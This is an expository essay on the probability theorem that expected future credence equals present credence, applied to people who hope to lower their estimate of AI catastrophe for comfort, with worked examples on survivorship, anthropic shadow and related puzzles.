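# Planning to lower one's AI catastrophe estimate for comfort, and the rule that expected evidence is conserved

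## AI catastrophe estimates and the wish to lower them

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory. It applies to a Bayesian, someone who holds beliefs in degrees and revises them by Bayes' rule whenever she learns something. Her degree of belief today must equal the average of the degrees of belief she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold each one. The theorem matters to people who are afraid of AI and plan, or simply expect, to lower their estimate of the danger because a lower number would be easier to live with.

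That estimate is called p(doom). Insiders used the term for years before it reached the newspapers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. A few weeks later the columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

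### Credence and p(doom)

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), usually given as a percentage. Someone with a credence of 40% in a claim is as confident of it as she would be of drawing a red marble at random from a bag of 40 red marbles and 60 blue ones. Textbooks often explain credence through bets, but marbles work better for human extinction because nobody would be left to collect on a bet. Her credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 100%, so if she gives catastrophe 40%, she must give its absence 60%.

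A person's p(doom) is the probability she assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The time limit also varies and is easily misreported. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) restated Hubinger's ten percent chance of destruction by 2036 as ten percent by 2030, which shortened the period from ten years to about four and made the estimate much more alarming. Some speakers also attach a condition, such as "if anyone builds superhuman AI", without saying how likely that condition is to be met.

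Comparing two estimates is useful only when they cover the same outcome and the same time period. Someone who gives 40% for "AI permanently ends human control this century" and later gives 15% for "AI kills everyone by 2036" may not have changed her mind.

Harford lists some unflattering motives for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, among them small talk, attention and reputation, and one good one, which is to make better decisions. The mathematician Gowers (2026) illustrates the good motive in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by even 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. Without a starting probability, nobody can do that calculation or weigh the result against other uses of a working life.

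*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. Each estimate rests on one person's judgment of how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to make AI systems do what their makers intend, how well governments will cope and what might go wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has offered figures, but Scribner quotes him calling such estimates a "wild guess" and a "gut feeling". A gut feeling can still be a credence. If the red marble and the catastrophe would surprise her equally, her credence is 40%, however she arrived at it.

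Someone whose p(doom) is a soft estimate will not quickly find out if it is wrong. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has forecasters define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that this is a poor way to check a prediction that everyone will die. A weather forecaster who shades her forecasts toward sunshine soon learns of her error from the rain and from complaints. Someone who shades her p(doom) toward comfort or despair may go decades without any sign of the error.

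### How evidence changes a credence

The standard rule of revision is conditionalization. When a person learns some fact E and nothing more, her new credence in a hypothesis H should be her old credence in H given E:

new P(H) = old P(H | E) = old P(H and E) / old P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". A small example shows how the rule works. Let H be the claim that AI causes a catastrophe, and suppose a woman gives it 40%. A laboratory is about to test whether a new AI system deceives the people who supervise it. She thinks the system has a 30% chance of passing if the world is headed for catastrophe and an 80% chance if it is not. (The figures are invented, and a real test would probably tell her less.)

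We can represent her credences as 100 equally likely cases. The system passes in 12 of the 40 cases that end in catastrophe and in 48 of the 60 that end well. When she learns that it passed, she can rule out every case in which it failed. That leaves 60 cases, 12 of which end in catastrophe, so her new credence in catastrophe is 12/60, or 20%. If the system had failed, 40 cases would have remained, 28 of them catastrophic, and her credence would have risen to 70%.

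The pass lowers her credence because she thought a pass was more likely in a safe world than in a doomed one. If she had thought it equally likely in both, she would have stayed at 40%, however relieved the headline made her feel. This calculation assumes that she learned of the pass "and nothing more". If she also knows that the company ran twenty tests and published only the successes, her evidence is that the company published a pass, and she has to work out how likely that was in each kind of world.

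An average weighted by probability counts each value in proportion to how likely it is. Suppose a bus takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth. The plain average of 20 and 60 is 40, which is too high because the slow day is rare. Weighting each time by its probability gives 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes. No single trip takes 24 minutes, but that is the average a passenger should expect before she knows which sort of day it is. The average of a person's later credences likewise weights each credence she might come to hold by the probability that she will hold it.

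### Living with a high estimate

*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports that more people are bringing anxieties about AI to therapy, although not all of these anxieties are about extinction. People who do fear extinction often fear for someone in particular. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, a parent explains that the loss of value across the universe for trillions of years seems worst in theory, but the feelings are very often about the writer's son. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, an essay by another parent, likens expecting doom to having a terminally ill loved one, except that the patient is everybody. The writer does not know whether their infant daughter will live to adolescence.

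In 2026, a person wrote on an internet forum that they were just beginning to feel viscerally that they might die within five years because of AI. The writer had felt this fear once before, on first encountering the arguments, and had since suppressed it with "barely-above-subconscious coping mechanisms". Most of these were reasons why large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, would not scale up to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Within a few weeks, the reasons stopped convincing what the writer called "my emotional brain", and the writer began to have nightmares and ruminate.

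The description is unusually honest. The reasons may have been good, and the writer mentions no refutation. But the writer had relied on them for calm as well as for an opinion about language models, and they stopped providing calm. The writer also expected the anxiety to grow much worse as AI improved, which is a forecast about a feeling. Fear and credence often move together, but one can change without the other, and conservation of expected evidence applies only to credence. A person can consistently expect to be less frightened next month with the same p(doom).

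An earlier appeal, on an effective altruism forum, came from a woman who described herself as a humble English literature graduate and wrote content for a living. At first she worried that a chatbot would take her job. Around the time Hinton left Google in 2023, she came across one of his interviews and started to worry that AI would kill her. She looked for less bleak views but mostly found much bleaker ones. She spent a good month looking for an article where she could read that only a minority of researchers expected the worst, but didn't find one. By the time she wrote, she was spending every free moment looking up the estimates of anyone who sounded credible and skimming technical arguments she couldn't follow. She compared the result to having diagnoses from about thirty doctors, and she no longer knew what to believe. Her friends and family thought the whole thing was ridiculous, and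 she could see nothing useful to do about the danger herself.

She went looking for reassurance and did not find it. One case proves little, but it shows that a person who seeks a lower estimate may not find one.

Gowers was troubled less by dread than by the duty that believing in the risk might bring. He writes that part of him had actively resisted thinking about it for this reason. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. He compares this to when he was younger and never read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. For similar reasons he put off reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues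 for a very high estimate. Once he had a copy, he finished it within 24 hours.

Gowers wanted to keep his estimate low, while the woman on the forum wanted to lower hers. Both chose what to read, or at least what to look for, with that aim. The relief they wanted was real, since a lower estimate can help people sleep better and feel free to go on living as before.

### The planner and her three plans

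Suppose a woman has a p(doom) of 40%, where p(doom) is her credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe before 2100. She expects the same credence to be 15% in a month, and she looks forward to the change because she sleeps badly at 40% and thinks she could get on with her life at 15%. We can call her the planner and the change a planned comforting revision, meaning a fall in her catastrophe estimate that she intends or foresees, and wants because it would bring relief. She might get from 40% to 15% in several ways, and the theorem does not apply equally to all of them.

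On plan (a), she adopts the lower number without reading anything new or looking for a mistake in her reasoning. From a chosen date, she tells herself that the chance is 15% and hopes she will come to believe it. People have long disputed whether comfort can ever be a reason to believe something. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* firmly rejects the idea, with a vow to take the truth over "any comforting falsehood, no matter how painful".

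Under plan (b), she reads until she feels reassured. One writer did something similar in public, first asking an online community for the case that humanity was doomed. The writer reported that the answers were frightening and, that same week, asked for the best arguments on the other side in *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can). Someone who replied to the 2026 forum writer suggested a similar remedy, arguing that anyone who hears mostly one side of an argument will find its conclusion looming. Reassuring material is easy to find. Shendruk introduced her article against p(doom) figures by telling readers that she thinks of its point whenever talk of AI doom takes off, and that "it helps."

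Wanting to hear the other side is normal, and someone who has heard only one side probably should. The planner's approach is harder to defend because she chooses articles that she expects to lower her estimate, and she stops reading when she feels better. She will keep looking even after ten articles have failed to reassure her, but won't open a second if the first one works.

On plan (c) she rechecks the 40% because she suspects that panic produced it. She may have settled on it late at night, after a week of alarming podcasts, and never reviewed her reasons when calm. Her 15% is then a guess at what she will find when she does. Her suspicion is reasonable. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* observes that depression seems to bias every prediction toward the negative. It also describes its writer's own pull toward certainty of doom, because uncertainty is hard to bear and bad news hurts less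 when there is no hope left to damage. By this account, a distressed person's estimate may well be wrong, and is more likely to be too high than too low. But the account doesn't give the size of the error, and 15% is a suspiciously convenient figure for her to expect.

All three plans face the same objection. If the planner knows she will end up with a lower estimate, she should already hold it, and if nothing supports the lower estimate, she has no reason to adopt it.

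The objection applies differently to each plan. Under plan (a), she has trouble explaining why she should believe 15% at all. Under plan (b), she will have reasons by the end of the month, but she can already guess which way they will move her estimate, and she has not let that guess affect what she thinks today. Plan (c) gives her part of an answer, since suspecting that the 40% came from panic is a reason to doubt it. But she already has that reason, a month before she plans to act on it.

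## Why a Bayesian's expected future credence equals the present one

The objection to the planner is that she should already hold any estimate she knows she will reach. It rests on a theorem with a three-line proof. Let H be the claim that AI causes a catastrophe, and let E be the claim that a particular AI system passes a particular safety test.

### The proof

1. P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)
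2. P(H and E) = P(H | E) × P(E), and P(H and not-E) = P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)
3. P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

Line 1 holds because the system either passes or doesn't, so every case that ends in catastrophe is counted exactly once. Line 2 is the definition of conditional probability with both sides multiplied by the probability of the condition. Substituting line 2 into line 1 gives line 3.

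So far the argument uses only arithmetic on the credences a person holds today. Under conditionalization, her new credence in H will be P(H | E) if she learns that the system passed and P(H | not-E) if she learns that it failed. The left-hand side of line 3 is therefore her current credence, and the right-hand side is the average of the credences she might hold after the test, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

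The earlier laboratory example fits the rule. The woman had a 60% chance of ending at 20% and a 40% chance of ending at 70%, which average to the 40% she started with. The test sorted her 100 cases into passes and failures without changing how many were catastrophic.

Now take the planner, who is also at 40%. Suppose she will hear the result of one test this month and thinks a pass and a failure equally likely. A pass would bring her down to 25% and a failure would bring her up to 55%:

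0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 55% = 40%

She can't plan for a pass to lower her estimate further without also planning for a failure to raise it further. If she decides that a pass should bring her down to 15%, then a failure has to bring her up to 65% for her credences to be consistent. A small fall can balance a large rise if the fall is more likely.

The same proof works for any number of outcomes. If exactly one of E1, E2, ..., En will turn out true, then

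P(H) = P(H | E1) × P(E1) + P(H | E2) × P(E2) + ... + P(H | En) × P(En)

This formula is the law of total probability. It is a special case of the law of total expectation, by which the average of any quantity equals the weighted average of its averages under each possible outcome. The result also holds over a series of tests. Suppose the planner hears about a second test after the first. From 25% she might go to 10% or 40%, and from 55% to 40% or 70%, with even chances each time. Her four possible final credences are 10%, 40%, 40% and 70%, which again average 40%, and the average would be the same after thirty tests in thirty days.

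Probabilists call a process like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is its present value. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, states that if someone is certain of remaining rational, their credence now should equal the expected value of their credence at any future time.

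### What the proof assumes

The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its assumptions. Several of those assumptions easily fail in ordinary life.

H must be the same proposition throughout. The planner's H, that a catastrophe occurs before 2100, meets this condition. "Catastrophe within the next ten years" covers a different period each year, so the theorem doesn't connect a credence in the 2026 version with one in the 2027 version.

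All the numbers must come from one coherent set of credences, that is, one that obeys the rules of probability. Suppose the planner gives catastrophe a 40% probability, thinks a pass and a failure equally likely, and expects to be at 25% after a pass and still at 40% after a failure. Her possible later credences average 32.5% rather than 40%, so at least one of her numbers has to change, but the theorem doesn't determine which. She may have underrated how alarming a failure would be or overrated how comforting a pass would be, or the 40% may be too high.

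The possible outcomes must also exclude one another and cover everything that could happen. "Pass" and "fail" may not be enough, since the laboratory could postpone the test or withhold the result. If the planner thinks she might hear nothing, silence is a third outcome, with its own probability and its own effect on her credence. People easily overlook it because nothing seems to happen when it occurs.

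For this equality to hold, she must conditionalize, and on something true. Suppose that she misreads one failure out of five as a pass. She then has a 60% chance of believing the system passed and moving to 25%, and a 40% chance of moving to 55%. Her expected later credence is 37%, three points below her present one, entirely because of the misreading. If she knows that she sometimes misreads failures, she can correct for it by conditionalizing on having seemed to read of a pass. By her own figures, the chance of catastrophe given that is 30%. If she moves to 30% instead of 25%, her expected later credence is 40% again.

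Finally, the planner must not forget what she has learned. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses an example by the philosopher William Talbott in which you are eating spaghetti tonight but know that you will later forget the meal and remember only that you have spaghetti at about one dinner in ten. You can therefore be sure that your future credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 10%, even though your credence now should be close to 100%. Conditionalization could never produce that fall, because it retains all the evidence you have learned. If the planner tends to remember reassuring articles and forget frightening ones, her estimate can fall steadily without any evidence to justify it.

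Briggs gives the conditions under which a person's present credence should equal the future credence she expects. The possible pieces of evidence must be exclusive and exhaustive, and she must be certain that she will conditionalize and that what she learns will be true. She must also know her present credences, which is hard for someone whose p(doom) is a gut feeling. If she doesn't know whether she is at 30% or 40%, she can't tell whether a forecast of 35% is a fall.

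### Whose expectation it is

The average in the theorem uses the planner's own probabilities, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that her credence is accurate. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 99% and 1% can both follow the rule perfectly for the rest of their lives, even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

Evidence can move a careful reasoner away from the truth. The economists Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, imagine Alice, who gives 10% to the possibility that her six-sided die is loaded. A fair die comes up five one time in six, while the loaded one would do so one time in five. If Alice throws a five, her credence that the die is loaded rises to about 11.8%, and if she throws anything else it falls to about 9.6%. If the die is in fact loaded, she still has an 80% chance of throwing something other than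 a five, so she will probably become slightly more confident that it is fair.

If the die is loaded, her expected credence that it is loaded is about 10.06% after one throw, up from 10%. Francetich and Kreps prove that as long as a Bayesian is right about how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, her credence in the true hypothesis rises on average, or stays the same if the evidence is uninformative. None of the many economists and statisticians they asked claimed to know this result, though I. J. Good had published a stronger version in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing.

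We can run the same calculation for the planner's test. Her figures imply that the system has about a 31% chance of passing if the world is headed for catastrophe and about a 63% chance if it isn't. Her average credence after the test is therefore about 46% if catastrophe is coming and about 36% if it isn't. Someone who knew which world she was in could predict which way her credence would move on average. She doesn't know, so she has to average the two figures, with 40% of the weight on the first and 60% on the second, which gives her present credence of 40%.

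This explains why a friend can sensibly predict a fall that the planner can't. Suppose the friend gives catastrophe only 5% but agrees with her about how informative the test is. He thinks a pass has about a 61% chance and expects her credence to average about 37% after the test. "You'll feel better about this in a month" may therefore be a coherent forecast from him. If she respects his judgment, she should treat his optimism as evidence and take account of it today. But she can't keep her own 40% and also use his forecast to predict her future credence.

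### Where the rule came from

The name comes from the blog post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote a bitter account of their trials in 1631. In his account, a wicked life proved the accused guilty, but so did a good one, because witches try to seem virtuous. Fear in prison also proved her guilt, as did calm, which was taken as putting on a bold front.

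For example, a magistrate might start with a 10% credence in the woman's guilt, then raise it to 30% if he hears that her life was wicked and to 20% if he hears that it was good. However he weights those two figures, their average lies between 20% and 30%, so it can't be 10%. Either he should have started higher, or at least one of his proofs is worthless as evidence of guilt. Yudkowsky points out that anyone watching a single trial would hear only one branch of the argument, whereas Spee, who served as confessor to many of the accused, could see every branch.

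Someone who wants comfort can make the magistrate's mistake in the other direction. When a laboratory reports a dangerous flaw in its system, she lowers her p(doom) because people are evidently looking for flaws. When it reports no flaw, she lowers her p(doom) because the system is evidently safe. Each inference sounds reasonable alone, but both can be right only if some other outcome, such as the laboratory publishing no report, would raise her estimate enough to offset the decreases.

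Yudkowsky concludes that a true Bayesian can look for evidence to test a theory but not to confirm it. Whatever strategy she uses, she must expect her confidence in a fixed proposition to be, on average, the same as it is now.

Statisticians and philosophers had the principle long before it had this name. In 1983 the statistician Michael Goldstein published *The Prevision of a Prevision*, about what one expects today to expect tomorrow ("prevision" is an old word for expectation). A year later the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a closely related principle, Reflection. The chapter *Reflection* (2017), from a book on the foundations of rational learning, opens with a passage in which Goldstein admits that he may be unable to describe now how or why his beliefs will change, but holds that coherence still offers logical guidance about those changes.

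Goldstein's admission matters because people often can't put what they have learned into a sentence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory called radical probabilism around such cases. In a dimly lit room, you may become more confident that a chair is green without becoming certain of anything, so there is no new fact to conditionalize on. Jeffrey's rule is to let the glimpse change your credence in E, keep your credences given E and given not-E as they were, and recompute:

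new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not-E) × new P(not-E)

Suppose the planner overhears part of a muffled conversation about her test, and her credence that the system passed rises from 50% to 80%. Her credence in catastrophe becomes 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 55%, which is 31%. If the conversation had sounded discouraging and lowered her credence in a pass to 20%, her credence in catastrophe would have become 49%. If she thought those two results equally likely beforehand, her expected later credence in catastrophe was 40%.

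Following Jeffrey's formula does not by itself guarantee the averaging rule. If she could foresee that any conversation would leave her 80% confident of a pass, she could also foresee the 31%, and the rule would fail. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, makes this point and derives the rule from a requirement about bets, without assuming anything about how beliefs change. The rule therefore holds even without strict conditionalization.

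Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, addresses the converse question of when a change of credence could have come from learning a proposition, even one that the person herself couldn't express. He starts from a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about a single change. With finitely many possibilities, the only requirement is that she not give a positive probability to something she had completely ruled out. A fall from 40% to 15% meets this requirement, so the fall alone can't show that the planner lowered the estimate for comfort rather than because of evidence.

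Huttegger then considers the set of credences the planner might end up with. Learning could account for that set if and only if her present credence is a weighted average of its members, for some choice of weights. If she might end the month at 15% or 60%, her present 40% lies between them, so the condition is met. If her only possibilities are 15% and 30%, no weights will give 40%, so no evidence could be behind the plan. Huttegger treats failing this condition as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that the change is irrational. Meeting it doesn't show that the change is rational, because a drug that put her at 15% or 60% at random would meet it too.

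### How far a credence can be expected to move

The theorem also limits how likely a large change in credence can be. For a large rise, suppose a person's credence is p, and let a be the chance she gives to its being at least x times as large on some later date. Those futures contribute at least a × x × p to her average, and the rest contribute at least zero because credences can't be negative. The average must equal p, so a × x × p can't be more than p, and a can't be more than 1/x.

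Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance can therefore think it at most 50% likely that her estimate will be 2% or higher next year, and at most 10% likely that it will be 10% or higher. Someone at 0.1% should be at least 99% sure that hers will be below 10%. People who dismiss the danger with a tiny estimate rarely seem to intend so strong a claim about their future opinions.

For falls, apply the same argument to her credence that there will be no catastrophe. That credence is now 1 − p. If her p(doom) falls to q or below, her credence in safety rises to at least 1 − q. The chance of this can be at most

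(1 − p) / (1 − q)

For the planner, p is 40% and q is 15%, so the limit is 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%. The table lists the limit for other starting points, along with the highest probability a person can assign to her estimate falling by half or more.

| Credence in catastrophe today | Greatest chance of being at 15% or lower | Greatest chance of being at half or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 94% | 89% |
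| 40% | 71% | 75% |
| 60% | 47% | 57% |
| 90% | 12% | 18% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |

People with high estimates face much tighter limits on how likely they can consider a large drop. Someone at 90% who thinks she will probably have calmed down to 15% by next year far exceeds that limit. Either she doesn't really hold the 90%, or she expects a change that learning can't account for.

Even 71% is probably too high for the planner's chance of reaching 15%. It would require her to become certain of catastrophe in every future where she doesn't reach 15%, because a 71% chance of 15% and a 29% chance of 100% average to about 40%, her present estimate. She presumably doesn't expect to become certain within one month. If she thinks her estimate could rise to 60% at most, her chance of reaching 15% is at most 44%, and if she thinks it could rise only to 55%, that chance is at most 37.5%.

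If she means that she is certain to be at 15% when she says she "expects" it, she breaks the rule, because her expected future credence is then 15% and her present one is 40%. But people often say they expect something when they merely find it likely. Suppose she means that she has a 60% chance of reaching 15%. To keep her present 40%, she must then expect a month without the reassurance to raise her estimate to 77.5% on average, nearly double what it is now. If she thinks she would simply stay at 40% in that case, her expected future credence is 25%, and she can't coherently keep both that forecast and her present estimate.

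## When a fall in the estimate can be predicted without error

The planner can be almost certain that her estimate will fall and still obey the rule. Suppose she sees a 95% chance that her estimate will be 38% at the end of the month and a 5% chance that it will be 78%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 40%, her current estimate. She can confidently expect a small fall because a large but unlikely rise balances it.

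The rule usually allows someone to predict which way her credence will move, though people often overstate it as a ban on doing so. She can't predict the direction if she is at 50% and the evidence is as likely to push her up as down, by the same amount. But suppose she is 99% sure that her candidate won yesterday's election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter. She should be 99% sure that her credence will rise one point, to 100%. There is a 1% chance that it will drop to zero, so her expected credence is still 99%.

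She will almost certainly end up at 100% once she opens the paper. If she moved to 100% beforehand to save time, she would be treating the other headline as impossible, though she thinks it has one chance in a hundred.

Belief in a general law works the same way. Suppose a birdwatcher is 90% confident that all ravens are black, and thinks that if the law is false, one raven in twenty is some other color. The next raven he sees has a 99.5% chance of being black, and if it is, his confidence will rise to about 90.5%. A raven of any other color would reduce it to zero. For years, he can predict before each outing that his confidence will rise, but he cannot add those rises to his confidence in advance.

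### Quiet years

A person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe can drift down in the same way. Suppose a man gives a 20% chance to a catastrophe within the next ten years, thinks it equally likely in each year, and learns nothing about AI in that time except whether the catastrophe has happened. We can picture his credences as 100 equally likely cases, with a catastrophe in two new cases each year and none in the other 80.

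After five quiet years he can rule out the ten cases in which the catastrophe would already have happened. Of the remaining 90, ten have a catastrophe still to come, so his credence is 10/90, or 11.1%. At the start he could have predicted this figure with 90% confidence. In the other 10% of cases the catastrophe has happened, and the credence that goes with that is 100%:

0.9 × 11.1% + 0.1 × 100% = 20%

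| Quiet years so far | Credence in a catastrophe within the ten years | Credence in a catastrophe next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 18.4% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 14.9% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

His total estimate for the rest of the decade falls every year, mostly because fewer years remain, even though the danger he sees in the coming year rises slightly.

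A period without a catastrophe is reassuring only to the extent that one might have happened during it. Someone who thinks AI can't become dangerous before 2035 learns nothing from a calm 2027. The planner's estimate covers the period up to 2100, and if she spreads her 40% evenly over those 74 years, a month without a catastrophe lowers it to 39.97%. If no other evidence changed her estimate, it would reach 15% in about 2081.

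The same arithmetic applies to warnings that did not come true. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a doctor warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 and then 500 milligrams and seems wrong each time, so the patient stops listening, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The essay compares the patient's reasoning to the complaint that safety advocates worried about each larger generation of AI systems and that every generation turned out to be harmless.

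How much the failed warnings should count depends on how likely the person issuing them thought disaster was. Suppose you are evenly divided between a theory on which each step has a 2% chance of disaster and a theory on which it has none. Three safe steps should lower your credence in the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. But if you are evenly divided between someone who predicts disaster with 90% confidence each time and someone who thinks it practically impossible, your estimate of the chance of disaster on the next step starts at 45% and should fall to about 0.09% after three safe steps. Anyone who cites past false alarms as a reason for calm therefore has to say how confident the people who raised them were.

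### Whether survivors may take comfort

If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be around to revise an estimate up to 100%. Every revision that the man in the example lives to make is downward. A record of his estimates would look like that of someone who started out too frightened and gradually corrected himself, even if his original 20% had been exactly right.

The theorem still holds because its proof uses only credences that he has today. One of them is his credence in catastrophe given that it has happened by year five, which is 100% whether or not anyone is alive to hold it then. So he can consistently say "My estimate is 20%, and if I'm alive in five years I expect it to be 11.1%". He can't adopt 11.1% now, because that figure is conditional on surviving the next five years.

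Some researchers doubt that even survivors are justified in lowering their estimate. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous the world is. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that Earth's long history gives a "false sense of security" because observers can only find themselves in places that happened to escape destruction.

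*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) considers a type of volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption and 50 have one, but people survive in only five of the histories with an eruption. Survivors therefore exist in 55 histories, and only five of these contain an eruption. Their records would suggest that the chance of an eruption is about 9%, but the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the event, the larger the discrepancy, and for events certain to kill everyone the paper concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

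They mainly discuss natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, extends the reasoning to predictions of doom, including those about AI. Its writer argues that we can only notice when doomsday preachers were wrong, because nobody is left to notice when they are right. On this view, the man in the example would get little or no comfort from his five quiet years.

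Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survivors can trust the record. He accepts the count of histories. If a survivor knew that the chance of an eruption was 50%, she should expect to find fewer eruptions in the record than that chance implies. But real survivors know the record and want to estimate the chance. They have two pieces of evidence, the number of past eruptions and the fact that none of them was fatal. The second is a sign that eruptions are rare, because a world with frequent eruptions would probably have been destroyed by now. According to Thomas, the 5.5 comes from leaving out this second piece of evidence.

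In the mathematics behind his reply, if each eruption leaves survivors with probability q, the probability of surviving k eruptions is q to the power k, whatever the underlying chance of an eruption. Once you know that there were k eruptions, your survival gives no further information about how often they happen. You can therefore estimate their frequency from the record as you would estimate the bias of a coin from a long series of tosses.

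A defender of the shadow may answer that coins are different, since people who toss coins are there to see every result. A commenter on the forum post raised this objection to a similar example with painted tiles, saying that you might see either a red tile or a blue one, but you can't observe that you are dead. Thomas replies with the example of Jill, a Martian whose own planet is in no danger. She studies Earth's history and could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out its inhabitants. Instead, she finds that they have survived for a very long time and concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Suppose that Jack, an Earthling, knows everything she does about both planets. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas can't see how this could bear on volcanoes. He argues that what a person should believe depends on the evidence she has,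 and that it doesn't matter in itself that she could not have had different evidence.

He also explains why the opposite view is tempting. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. But if she knows that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Survival resembles the second net, because the existence of anyone to look at the record is already evidence about the danger.

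Thomas acknowledges that his argument relies on a disputed assumption. He holds that people should match their credences to known chances in the ordinary way, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. This is false under some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) agrees with him at least that a person's survival is some evidence that a large share of humanity survived.

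The case for counting survival seems even stronger for the man with the ten-year estimate. If he decided that five quiet years told him nothing about whether a catastrophe was coming, he would have to stay at 20% and spread it over the remaining five years, at 4% a year. After nine quiet years, he would have to give a catastrophe in the tenth year a 20% chance, ten times the 2% he originally gave it, although he had learned only that nothing had happened. Ćirković and colleagues are estimating unknown rates from geological records, so they need not accept this conclusion. But anyone who refused to count survival in the man's case would seem to have to accept it.

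### When more worry should come first

A predictable change can also go the other way. Suppose a woman is 80% confident that the next generation of AI systems will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her present estimate should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

There is an 80% chance that her estimate will rise by eight points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32. If she says 20% today because the systems still seem abstract to her, but knows she would say 50% once she met them, she has made a mistake, because her 80% confidence that they are coming should already have brought her estimate to at least 40%.

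A person can even expect to become more worried about something that she thinks probably won't happen. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suggested an example in which you are in a boat on a river and are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will learn this from a sign one mile ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, and you won't find out how big it is until you get there. Your credence that you will die is 8%. You are also 80% confident that you will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, which would raise your credence to 10%.

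Most likely, with a probability of 72%, your estimate rises from 8% to 10% and then drops to zero when the waterfall turns out to be small. There is a 20% chance that you see the sign and relax at once, and an 8% chance that you go over the big waterfall.

A person may reasonably think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive within a few decades, that it carries a modest risk of catastrophe, and that nobody will be able to tell beforehand whether the risk is real. She can foresee that she should become more worried as AGI gets closer and no obstacle appears. This depends on the danger giving no early sign. If the danger could be detected early, as a big waterfall can be heard from a mile off, the absence of signs would be good news, and her estimate might fall before AGI arrives.

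In the river example, your worry should also grow only slightly when no sign appears, from 8% to 10%. If you find yourself at 50% instead, either you learned something else on the way or you never really believed that a waterfall had only a 10% chance of being big.

### The cable guy

A puzzle by the philosopher Alan Hájek seems to describe a change of credence that you can be certain will happen and still can't take into account beforehand. A cable installer will come to your house between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and every moment is equally likely. You have to bet at even odds on the morning or the afternoon. Each has a 50% chance, so you should be indifferent. But you know that some time will pass after 8 a.m. before he arrives, even if only a few seconds, and you will then consider the afternoon more likely because part of the morning has gone by without him. You are therefore certain that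 your credence in the afternoon will be above 50% at some moment, so it seems that it should be above 50% now.

Consider your credences at any time you can name in advance, such as 10 a.m. There is a 25% chance that he will already have come, in which case your credence in the morning will be 100%. There is a 75% chance that he won't have come, and then two of the remaining six hours are in the morning, so your credence in the morning will be one third:

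0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33.3% = 50%

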